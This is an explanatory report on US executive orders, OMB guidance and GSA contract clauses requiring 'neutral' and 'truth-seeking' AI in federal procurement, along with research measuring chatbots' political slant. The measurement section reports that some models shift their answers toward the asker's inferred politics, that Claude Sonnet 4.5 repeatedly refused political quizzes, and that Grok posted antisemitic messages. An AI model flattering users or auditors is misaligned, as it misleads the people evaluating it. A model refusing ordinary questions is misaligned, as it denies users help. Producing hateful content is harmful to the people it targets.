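- tutorials or other guidance for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which an email inbox is enough.

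Large developers already publish most of this. None of the four items has to include a measurement of political slant, although a developer may put one on its model card.

An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can ask for enhanced disclosure. It may ask about system prompts, content filters, training steps that affect accuracy, and any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of a foreign country or a US state. It may also request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gave the example of "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester might ask a model to argue for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and compare the length, quality and warnings of the two answers. He did not tell agencies to run such tests themselves, and he set no minimum score for models.

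Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, the end of the 90 days Trump had allowed after OMB's guidance. The new policies had to include a process for employees to report biased outputs. Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material" in the contract, to make disclosure a condition of payment. The memorandum does not repeat the order's provision on decommissioning costs, but agencies still have to follow the order.

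Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advises contractors that failing to meet a material term could also expose them to suspension from federal contracting or claims under the False Claims Act. That statute lets the government, and whistleblowers on its behalf, sue companies that knowingly make false claims for federal money. A vendor that makes a careless statement about a model's neutrality could therefore lose more than the contract. The law firm also stresses that the guidance bans no particular model and requires agencies only to demand information.

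The exceptions are broad, covering national security systems, models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administrative work. For image and voice generators, agencies should follow the guidance "where practicable". Crowell & Moring finds this flexibility notable because Trump had complained about AI-generated images.

The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, 13 months before the presidential term ends on 20 January 2029, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no end date and would stay in place if the memorandum expired, as would the terms in contracts that agencies had already signed. But agencies would no longer have common instructions on what to ask vendors, and each would have to decide for itself what neutrality meant. OMB can prevent the expiry by issuing a short notice, so the date does little to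 constrain the administration beyond giving it an occasion to reconsider.

### The order on state laws

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented it as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime", and much of the order concerns the burden of following 50 sets of state rules. Trump also complained in the order that state laws were "increasingly responsible for requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models".

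His example was a Colorado law, not yet in effect, that requires developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

If a bank's model accurately predicts which borrowers will default, adjusting the predictions so that the bank approves two groups at similar rates will make them less accurate, which is Trump's worry. But predictions can also be wrong about a group because the model learned from too few of its members, and correcting that makes them more accurate. Trump cited no case in which the Colorado law had required a false result. Like most of Biden's equity provisions, the law concerns decisions about people. It does not regulate what a chatbot says about race.

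The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepts protections such as child safety and transparency but opposes "Colorado-style ideological mandates". On this view, a state that makes companies look for unequal effects is taking a political side, which is also what critics had said of Biden's order.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump used the powers of several federal bodies. He gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force that would sue states. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list burdensome state laws, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs", and to make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces, overrides state laws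 that require such alterations.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and on what state governments buy and use. If Congress passed such a bill, a state could still set its own terms for the models its agencies buy, much as Trump had done for federal agencies.

### How the two main orders differ

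Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Trump's Executive Order 14319 both committed the government to a value in AI, but they are not mirror images.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14319 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Agencies' use of AI, and security risks from the largest models | Language models that agencies buy |
| Instrument | Tasks for agencies, OMB guidance, and reporting duties under the Defense Production Act | Contract terms, following OMB guidance |
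| Value named | Equity and civil rights, as goals | Truth-seeking and neutrality as goals, with DEI as the named dogma to avoid |
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security measures and test results for very large models | None unless they supply the government; then meet the two principles, partly through disclosure |
| Exceptions | Separate rules for national security systems; independent regulators only encouraged to act | Judgments that users prompt or can readily see; national security systems, through OMB's guidance |
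| Duration | 448 days, until revocation | No end date, though OMB's guidance expires in December 2027 |

Biden placed a legal duty concerning security on some developers, whether or not they sold to the government. Trump's order legally binds fewer companies, but it deals directly with the content of a model's answers.

### Whether an order that names one ideology can be neutral

In an order requiring neutrality, Trump named only one ideology, and his opponents tend to support it. His three examples all involve race or gender and all lean the same way politically. He did not mention Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had posted praise of Hitler two weeks before he signed the order.

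Officials deciding which complaints about a model deserve attention will learn from the order what kind of bias the president cares about, and so will vendors. A vendor might respond by removing a left-wing slant and ignoring a right-wing one, or by training its model to avoid subjects such as systemic racism even when a user asks a factual question about them. The model would then satisfy the complaint about DEI but violate the truth-seeking principle.

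The administration answers that the words "such as" make DEI only an example. The rule for developers bars all "partisan or ideological judgments", so a vendor that deliberately built a hidden conservative slant into a model would also break it. A government may also begin with the problem it has seen, and Gemini's pictures were a failure, as Google admitted. OMB's version of the principle names no ideology, and its suggested tests with paired political prompts would reveal a slant in either direction.

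This argument defends the operative words well, but it is weaker as a defence of how officials are likely to apply them. Axios reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. OMB's memorandum carries out the order and cannot amend it, so officials can still use the order's statement of purpose to decide what counts as a dogma. No document defines the term, so a lot depends on who holds the office. A later president could keep the order's text, drop the examples, and direct agencies to look for a different ideology.

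### Whether the First Amendment allows the condition

The First Amendment generally forbids the government to penalise speech for the view it expresses. Courts have not settled whether a language model's answers are its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social-media company expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show under its own standards. A developer makes comparable choices in post-training. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

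If models' answers are protected speech, Trump could not ban models that favour DEI. It is less clear whether he may refuse to buy them. A government can usually specify what it wants in a product it buys, and an agency that orders a training manual does not violate the author's rights by asking for a balanced one. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients on abortion. In 2013, however, it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That rule governed what the groups professed outside the work the government was paying for.

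The administration can argue that its order is permissible. The order covers only models that agencies buy, lets vendors comply partly by disclosing documents, and leaves them free to sell any model to other customers.

Trump told agencies to buy models "developed in accordance with" the principles, but developers often train one model for all their customers. If an agency insisted on changes to that training, its condition would also affect what the company offers the public, and would look more like the rule that the Court rejected in 2013. An agency that asked only for documents, or for a different system prompt, would have a stronger case. An agency that ended a contract because a company's executives had criticised the president would have the weakest case, since the Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects contractors from that kind of retaliation.

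Trump's order on state laws told the commerce secretary to look for rules that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to disclose information. On the same day, OMB told agencies to request disclosures from vendors. The two positions are consistent if selling to the government is voluntary, because a company can choose not to sell but must obey state law. That distinction is weaker because the government is such a large customer. Crowell & Moring describes the federal government as the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, and calls the guidance its "most significant regulation yet of AI". A vendor that depends on federal business may well change its model rather than sue, in which case no court would decide whether the condition was lawful.

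## 2026: the order becomes contract terms, and Congress changes hands

GSA published drafts of its contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026, took two rounds of public comments, and issued the final text on 28 September. Most of the clause concerns data, such as who owns what federal employees type into a model and how quickly vendors must report a breach. The rules on ideology fill only a small part of it. GSA made them stricter in June and deleted most of them in September.

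### Three versions of the clause

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA copied the Unbiased AI Principles into it almost word for word and named DEI as the example of a dogma. Contractors had to make undefined "commercial efforts" to follow the principles. GSA also left out the order's exception for judgments that users request or can readily see, so a company that openly sold a chatbot with a Catholic point of view could not rely on that exception.

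Contractors also had to make commercial efforts to implement, when asked, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. If a contract signed in 2026 were still in force in 2029, this term would also cover the next president's directives.

In June GSA narrowed most of the clause but tightened the part on ideology. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) notes that GSA deleted the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles. A reseller could no longer excuse a biased model by pointing to the developer's usual commercial practice. GSA also removed the reference to DEI, which made it clearer that a conservative slant would break the rule too.

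| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Ensure compliance | Make "reasonable efforts" |
| Standard for the model | Truthful and neutral, with DEI as the named dogma | Truthful and neutral, with no dogma named | Accurate and objective on factual questions |
| Building in partisan judgments | Forbidden if intentional | Forbidden if intentional, with a list of methods | No ban |
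| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs the vendor may owe | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Up to 25% of the affected order |

According to Mondaq (2026), the final version replaces the framework of principles with a single obligation. GSA also cut "historical" from "historical accuracy", the phrase in Trump's order that recalls Gemini's pictures.

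Suppose a model gets its facts right but always argues for gun control at greater length than against it. Under the June draft, the contractor would have failed to supply a neutral tool. Under the final clause, the contractor probably complies, although an official could still argue that the answers lack "objectivity".

The government kept most of its power to act on such an argument. FedScoop reports that it can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the model's use without first showing a performance problem. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that significantly increases bias in a model's outputs. GSA gave up a rule that vendors could read in advance but kept its discretion, which vendors may find harder to plan for.

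The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists document and productivity tools among the products the final clause covers. GSA's June draft, like Trump's 2020 order, had exempted AI inside common products such as word processors.

### What the commenters asked for and won

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the data company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, arguing that GSA had no authority to write a government-wide rule. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also releases open models, objected that the publisher of a freely downloadable model may never see any government data and could not meet the clause's duties.

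The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, made the most practical objection to the neutrality rule in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It wrote that contractors in general cannot "guarantee model neutrality". A duty to ensure neutrality would make resellers liable for the developer's training decisions.

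The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable and for relief for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Some of these developers got relief. Contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of models whose code and training data are also public, but this exemption does not cover models for which only the weights are public.

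Civil-liberties groups also objected to the principles, mainly because they feared political misuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology listed the principles as a key concern in a joint letter. When GSA cut most of the language, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

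Others were more cautious. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supports testing models for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean whatever an official dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still interpret "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor, though he sees less room for that than in the earlier drafts. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles," but contractors must still supply documents about them on request.

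GSA's spokesperson attributed the revisions to comments from stakeholders and a wish to "improve commercial workability". That suggests vendors' objections mattered, but GSA did not say which ones persuaded it. Opposition from companies and advocacy groups weakened a president's directive while he was still in office.

But GSA could not change the directive. Executive Order 14319 and OMB's memorandum still require agencies to include terms on both principles in their contracts, so an agency that buys through GSA may need to add its own wording on neutrality.

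### Strict terms at Energy, flexible ones at the Pentagon

The Energy Department wrote such terms months before GSA finished its own. *Acquisition Letter 2026-05* (Energy Department, 2026), issued on 8 May, requires the department's contracting officers to put a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" into new contracts immediately. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function. It excludes management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories, because applying the principles to research is complicated.

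Trump's order told developers not to intentionally encode ideological judgments. The Energy Department's clause is stricter in one way, because it requires that a model's default answers do not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", so a vendor could break it unintentionally.

Read literally, this also conflicts with truth-seeking, because a model that accurately explains how burning coal warms the climate puts the opposite viewpoint at a disadvantage. The clause does not specify which principle takes priority.

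Energy also requires the vendor to test its model for political and demographic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and to recheck compliance with the rule every year. If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense, if necessary by adjusting the model. If the vendor misses the deadline for the fix, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract.

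The same letter, which Energy's officials are using to carry out an order against DEI, keeps some older aims. It requires an assessment of civil-rights implications before a purchase, and says bias matters because the government is obliged "to serve all citizens equitably".

The Pentagon acted later and gave its buyers more discretion. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent templates to the armed services and defence agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a form for choosing how much a vendor must disclose, standard language for requests for bids, and contract terms. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks.

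The trade publication MeriTalk reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. If a contractor then fails to take the required corrective action, the department can treat this as a breach of a material term.

Such a notice may stem from a single answer, which is weak evidence of slant because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. It may also encourage narrow fixes. A vendor with three weeks to reply can add an instruction about the disputed topic to the system prompt without changing the model's tendencies on other topics.

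### Fifteen months from order to clause

GSA issued its clause 432 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14319, and the clause became mandatory for new solicitations 453 days after the signing. Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days. If Trump's order had lasted that long, it would have ended five days before the clause took effect.

The comparison somewhat overstates the delay. The Energy Department had a working clause after 289 days, and OMB had told agencies to include terms on the principles in new requests for bids from December 2025. GSA's clause also covers data ownership, foreign control and security, so the dispute over neutrality was only one reason the process took so long.

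Agencies can move much faster when the task is simpler. On 26 March 2026 Trump signed an order on DEI activities by federal contractors. According to GSA (2026), the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules issued a deviation with a new clause 25 days later, on 20 April. Lawyers have long experience of writing rules like this one about what contractors do. The AI clause is harder to write because it covers how a model answers, which many contractors cannot control and which there is no agreed way to measure.

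GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November and then begin formal rulemaking. If the clause survives unchanged, it will have been in force for 27 months when Trump's term ends. A president who wants to influence models through contracts therefore has to start early, and one who inherits such contracts may need a similar period to replace their terms.

### Grok and Anthropic

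The administration also chooses which vendors to pursue. Hickok reports that a coalition including her own organisation warned OMB that buying xAI's Grok would violate Trump's order, citing examples of its conspiratorial and inflammatory answers. GSA has nevertheless offered Grok to agencies under a government-wide agreement since September 2025. Grok is a useful test of whether officials apply the neutrality principle to a slant the president's supporters may not mind.

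Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Defense Department, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from defence work and put pressure on other defence contractors to drop it.

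Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the designation and the resulting ban were unlawful, MeriTalk reported. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked both while the lawsuit continued, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. But in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate statute, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic while that case continued.

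The disagreement was about what the military may do with Claude, though the word "woke" makes it sound like a dispute over the model's opinions. A model could answer every political question evenly and still refuse to help with surveillance, or lean strongly to the left on abortion and taxes and still do whatever the Pentagon asked.

GSA's drafts dealt with ideology separately from uses and refusals. The March draft, released a week after Trump's ban, gave the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, though GSA added that vendors need not retrain their models. The Unbiased AI Principles appeared in another part of the draft. In June GSA dropped the terms on uses and refusals but tightened the rule on ideology. In September it dropped most of that rule too.

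But the two disputes are connected in practice. A vendor that watched the government cut off Anthropic over permitted uses, while publicly calling it "woke", has reason to worry about being seen as progressive, whatever its contracts require.

### One portal for the whole government

On 29 September, the day after GSA issued its clause, Trump signed orders on the term "Super Intelligence" and on a government portal, America.gov. The new term has little bearing on ideology, because OMB's memorandum and GSA's clause apply to large language models, and renaming AI in general does not change what those models must do.

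A single conversational portal for federal information could matter more. People now get this information from many websites and offices, and agencies buy different models on different terms. If most questions to the government went through one portal, whoever wrote its system prompt would influence the answers millions of people received about benefits, vaccines, taxes or voting. The administration would need to change one product instead of persuading dozens of agencies and vendors.

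The First Amendment would offer limited protection against a slant in those answers, because courts let the government express its own views and would probably treat an official portal as government speech.

Such a slant could also be hard to detect. Archivists can compare the old and new versions of an agency's web page, but a chatbot composes a separate answer for each user, so outsiders would have to ask the same questions repeatedly over time and record the answers. A single portal would at least give them one place to test.

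The portal's reach would still have limits, because people can ask a commercial chatbot the same questions, and agencies that use AI to decide someone's benefits must still carry out OMB's checks for high-impact uses. A new president could also rewrite the system prompt on the first day, so the portal would let one administration reach more people but would not by itself make that administration's values last longer.

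### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Trump will be president throughout its two-year term.

Democrats cannot repeal Executive Order 14319 on their own. Opponents can filibuster most bills in the Senate, which blocks a vote until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. A Senate majority could abolish that rule, but Trump could still veto a repeal bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Neither party has held that many seats in both chambers since the 1960s.

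The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel some agency rules through a resolution that can't be filibustered. It would not help here, even if OMB's memorandum or GSA's clause counts as a rule, because the president can veto that resolution too.

Bills that the president needs give Democrats more leverage. Congress could add a line to an annual spending bill barring agencies from using money to enforce the neutrality principle. Trump could veto the whole bill, but he would risk a government shutdown. Democrats would face the same risk if they insisted on the line, and they may prefer to use their bargaining power on health care or immigration. They would also need some Republican votes in the Senate.

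Congress could also act through the annual defence authorisation act, which it has used for AI policy before. The definition of AI in GSA's March draft comes from the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence act for 2023. A future defence act could, for example, require the Pentagon to publish its tests for political bias, or could replace the Pentagon's templates with a different standard.

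Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can call officials and company executives to hearings, issue subpoenas, and ask the Government Accountability Office to audit how agencies apply the principles. They could ask why GSA offers Grok, or demand the benchmarks that officials use to detect "ideological content". The administration may resist, and court fights over subpoenas can last for years. But vendors will now face questions from both parties, which gives them a reason not to change a model in ways that only the White House would like.

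The election also makes it harder for Republicans to entrench the principles. A House bill, H.R. 5315, would write them into statute and, according to the summary on Congress.wiki (2025), would name DEI as an example of an ideology. The site listed the bill's last action as 11 September 2025. The bill expires if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by 3 January, and it would need Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster before then.

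After that date, Republicans will need Democratic support in both chambers to turn the principles into law, and Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to enact equity requirements. Unless the parties compromise or a court intervenes, federal policy on the values of AI models will still rest on executive orders in January 2029, which the next president will be able to revoke without Congress.

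## Whether the directives changed the models' political slant

Most leading models leaned left before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and most still leaned left in 2026, after President Trump replaced Biden's policy with his own. One series of weekly tests showed a small drift to the right. xAI's Grok moved further right, but xAI made its best-known changes to Grok before Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The reliability of these findings depends on how researchers measure slant.

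### Questionnaires, paired prompts and user ratings

The most common way to measure a model's political slant is to give it a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test presents 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion, asks how strongly the respondent agrees with each, and converts the answers into a position on an economic and a social scale. The test is easy to run and repeat, but people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and many models decline at first. When a chatbot declined, researchers for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* told it up to five times to pick one of the options. The resulting scores are based on forced choices, which may differ from what the model writes in reply to an open question.

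Answers also shift with the wording and with who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest had 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. For each question, they measured how far the distribution of a model's answers was from that of each party's. On a yes-or-no question, this distance is the difference in the share who say yes. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans favour a policy, and a model favours it in 70% of its answers, the model is 10 points from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats on that question.

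On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time. Adding a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican lowered that share to 14–43%, while a sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. This may be partly because the models respond to an ordinary quiz prompt as if a left-leaning person had written it. When asked which option the unnamed questioner wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its own answers is weak evidence of how it produced them. Still, a federal official who mentions being a conservative while testing a model could get a very different result from a colleague who mentions nothing.

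A model's measured slant also depends on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about political principles, with their votes on real Swiss referendums. The models sided with the left on principles and with the centre-right on specific bills. The paper's preferred explanation is that models reject more proposals once the trade-offs are concrete. Because left-wing parties recommend change more often, a model that rejects proposals from every side will appear to have moved right.

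Paired prompts, the method OMB suggested to agencies, come closer to ordinary use. A tester can request arguments for both sides of an issue, or ask about the same subject from a liberal and a conservative angle. But this method measures equal treatment, not accuracy, so a model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would get a perfect score. Testers also usually have another AI model judge the thousands of answers, and that model may have a slant of its own.

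Researchers can instead show the answers to people from both parties and ask which way the answers lean. This measures perceived slant, which matters if the aim is a chatbot that both sides trust. However, a correct answer can look slanted to someone who has the facts wrong.

### The slant before July 2025

ChatGPT leaned left before Biden issued Executive Order 14110, so the order could not have created this slant. In early 2023 the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and according to *POW* (2025), 14 of them showed a preference for left-leaning views. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that he gave 11 tests to 24 models in 2024, and that most of the models gave left-of-centre answers. Companies have since replaced those models, so his results now serve mainly as a baseline.

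Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall provided another baseline in May 2025, two months before Trump's order. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 ratings, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Stanford's business school reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Respondents rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

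Some models had also moved right before the order. Euronews (2025) reported in February 2025 that Chinese researchers had asked several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass questions more than 3,000 times each. Later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave answers further to the right than earlier ones, though still on the libertarian left. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reported that the researchers suggested technical causes, such as different training data or changes to OpenAI's filters for political topics. OpenAI had released both models before Trump returned to office, so a further drift after July 2025 would not by itself suggest that his order caused it.

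### Grok's changes in 2025

In July 2025, a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, he released a version the next day that answered "sub-replacement fertility rates".

During the same period, on 6 July, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Two days later Grok was posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line. The company later put most of the blame on other instructions, which it said had been active for about 16 hours. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) treats the episode as a sign that a developer can also steer a model towards socially regressive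 views.

The New York Times asked the May and July versions of Grok the same political questions. According to Brookings, the answers moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Brookings' own researchers found Grok clearly to the right of its 2024 position on the Political Compass Test, but it was still an "establishment liberal" on Pew's Political Typology Quiz.

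Brookings attributes the shift mainly to fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Edited instructions better explain an overnight change to one answer, because retraining and testing a large model usually takes longer. Both could have contributed to the shift between May and July.

Executive Order 14319 did not cause the changes to Grok, because Trump signed it on 23 July, after they were made. The owner's preferences are a better explanation. Grok's developer changed particular answers within a day, so if other companies left their models' answers unchanged, technical difficulty alone would not explain it.

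Shifting a whole model is harder. The right-wing social network Gab trained its chatbot, Arya, to be conservative. In Brookings' tests, Arya scored further right than any other chatbot but gave inconsistent answers on 42.5% of the questions. A year later, The Washington Post found that Arya made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

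### Measurements after the order

Brookings made the most direct before-and-after comparison. In autumn 2025 its researchers gave the two quizzes to seven chatbots, using the wording of Rozado's 2024 tests and asking each question three times in a new chat. They found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become more conservative in response to politics in Washington. But they ran the tests only a few months after Trump signed his directive, and developers may need longer to train and release a new model.

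OpenAI published a test of its own models in October 2025. As OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) explains, it wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
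- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

On OpenAI's scale, 0 means no bias and 1 means a great deal. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. The score combines different faults, so a lower number does not mean that a model has moved right. OpenAI did find that strongly worded liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than conservative ones did. It also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show political bias, but that total covers answers on every subject, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles politics. GPT-5 came out about two weeks after Trump's order, so OpenAI must have done nearly all of the model's training before the order.

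A month later Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests. The requests covered 150 topics and tasks such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. The main measure was the share of pairs in which a model helped both sides equally well.

In 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models and counted how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder interpreted the results as a sign that Trump's order had not removed the slant.

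| Developer | Pairs treated even-handedly, Anthropic's test (2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, Post's test as reported by The Decoder (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1), 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

Anthropic also tested Meta's Llama 4, which scored only 66%. The Post found that 70% of answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro contained only left-leaning arguments. The four companies ranked in the same order on both tests, but the tests suggest very different amounts of bias. A model can write equally good essays for and against higher taxes on the wealthy, then give only one side's arguments when a user asks whether taxes should rise.

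Anthropic's comparison has some weaknesses. The company ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It also used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, the two models agreed on 92% of the even-handedness ratings, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

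A model can seem willing to answer under one test method and unwilling under another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test, but Brookings found that it repeatedly refused to answer the political quizzes, which the previous version had not done. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards against political questions. An unwillingness to take sides would explain both results.

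Grok's results are also mixed. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026). News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while the other three leaned left. The Post found that Grok gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones, though it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, as Musk does. A developer could produce this pattern by intervening on a few subjects, and a test's result would then depend heavily on which topics it covered.

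The best evidence of a rightward shift in the mainstream models comes from *Changing Tunes*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning workshop. It tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions about real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The size of these shifts varied by topic and model. They often coincided with new model versions, so they probably reflect changes in training more than edits to instructions.

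These results provide little evidence about how contract terms affect models, because OMB did not require such terms until December 2025 and GSA's clause came after all of these tests. The tests mainly show how developers behaved when they could anticipate such terms.

### Rival explanations

The ranking of the companies by political slant has barely changed since before the order. In May 2025 users rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, and a year later the Post did the same. Metaxa and Engler (2026) note in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that Google had already restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections. This suggests that each company's own approach matters more than an order that applies to all of them.

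Training explains much of the slant that remains. Brookings points to the large amount of training text from Reddit, whose users lean left, and earlier experiments showed that politically one-sided text shifts a model's answers. But according to *MillStone* (2025), Rozado found that models were fairly neutral after the first stage of training, when they learn from large amounts of text, and moved left during fine-tuning. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites other researchers who found the same. The neutral results may partly reflect random answers, because a model at the first stage often continues a text instead of answering the question, and random choices average out near the centre.

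If fine-tuning does cause much of the slant, developers can reduce it fairly directly. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, were more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. This is consistent with companies' choices affecting slant, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

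Reducing the slant can also conflict with accuracy. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which training a model to be truthful made it lean further left. A vendor that trained its model to follow Trump's truth-seeking principle could therefore do worse on a test of neutrality.

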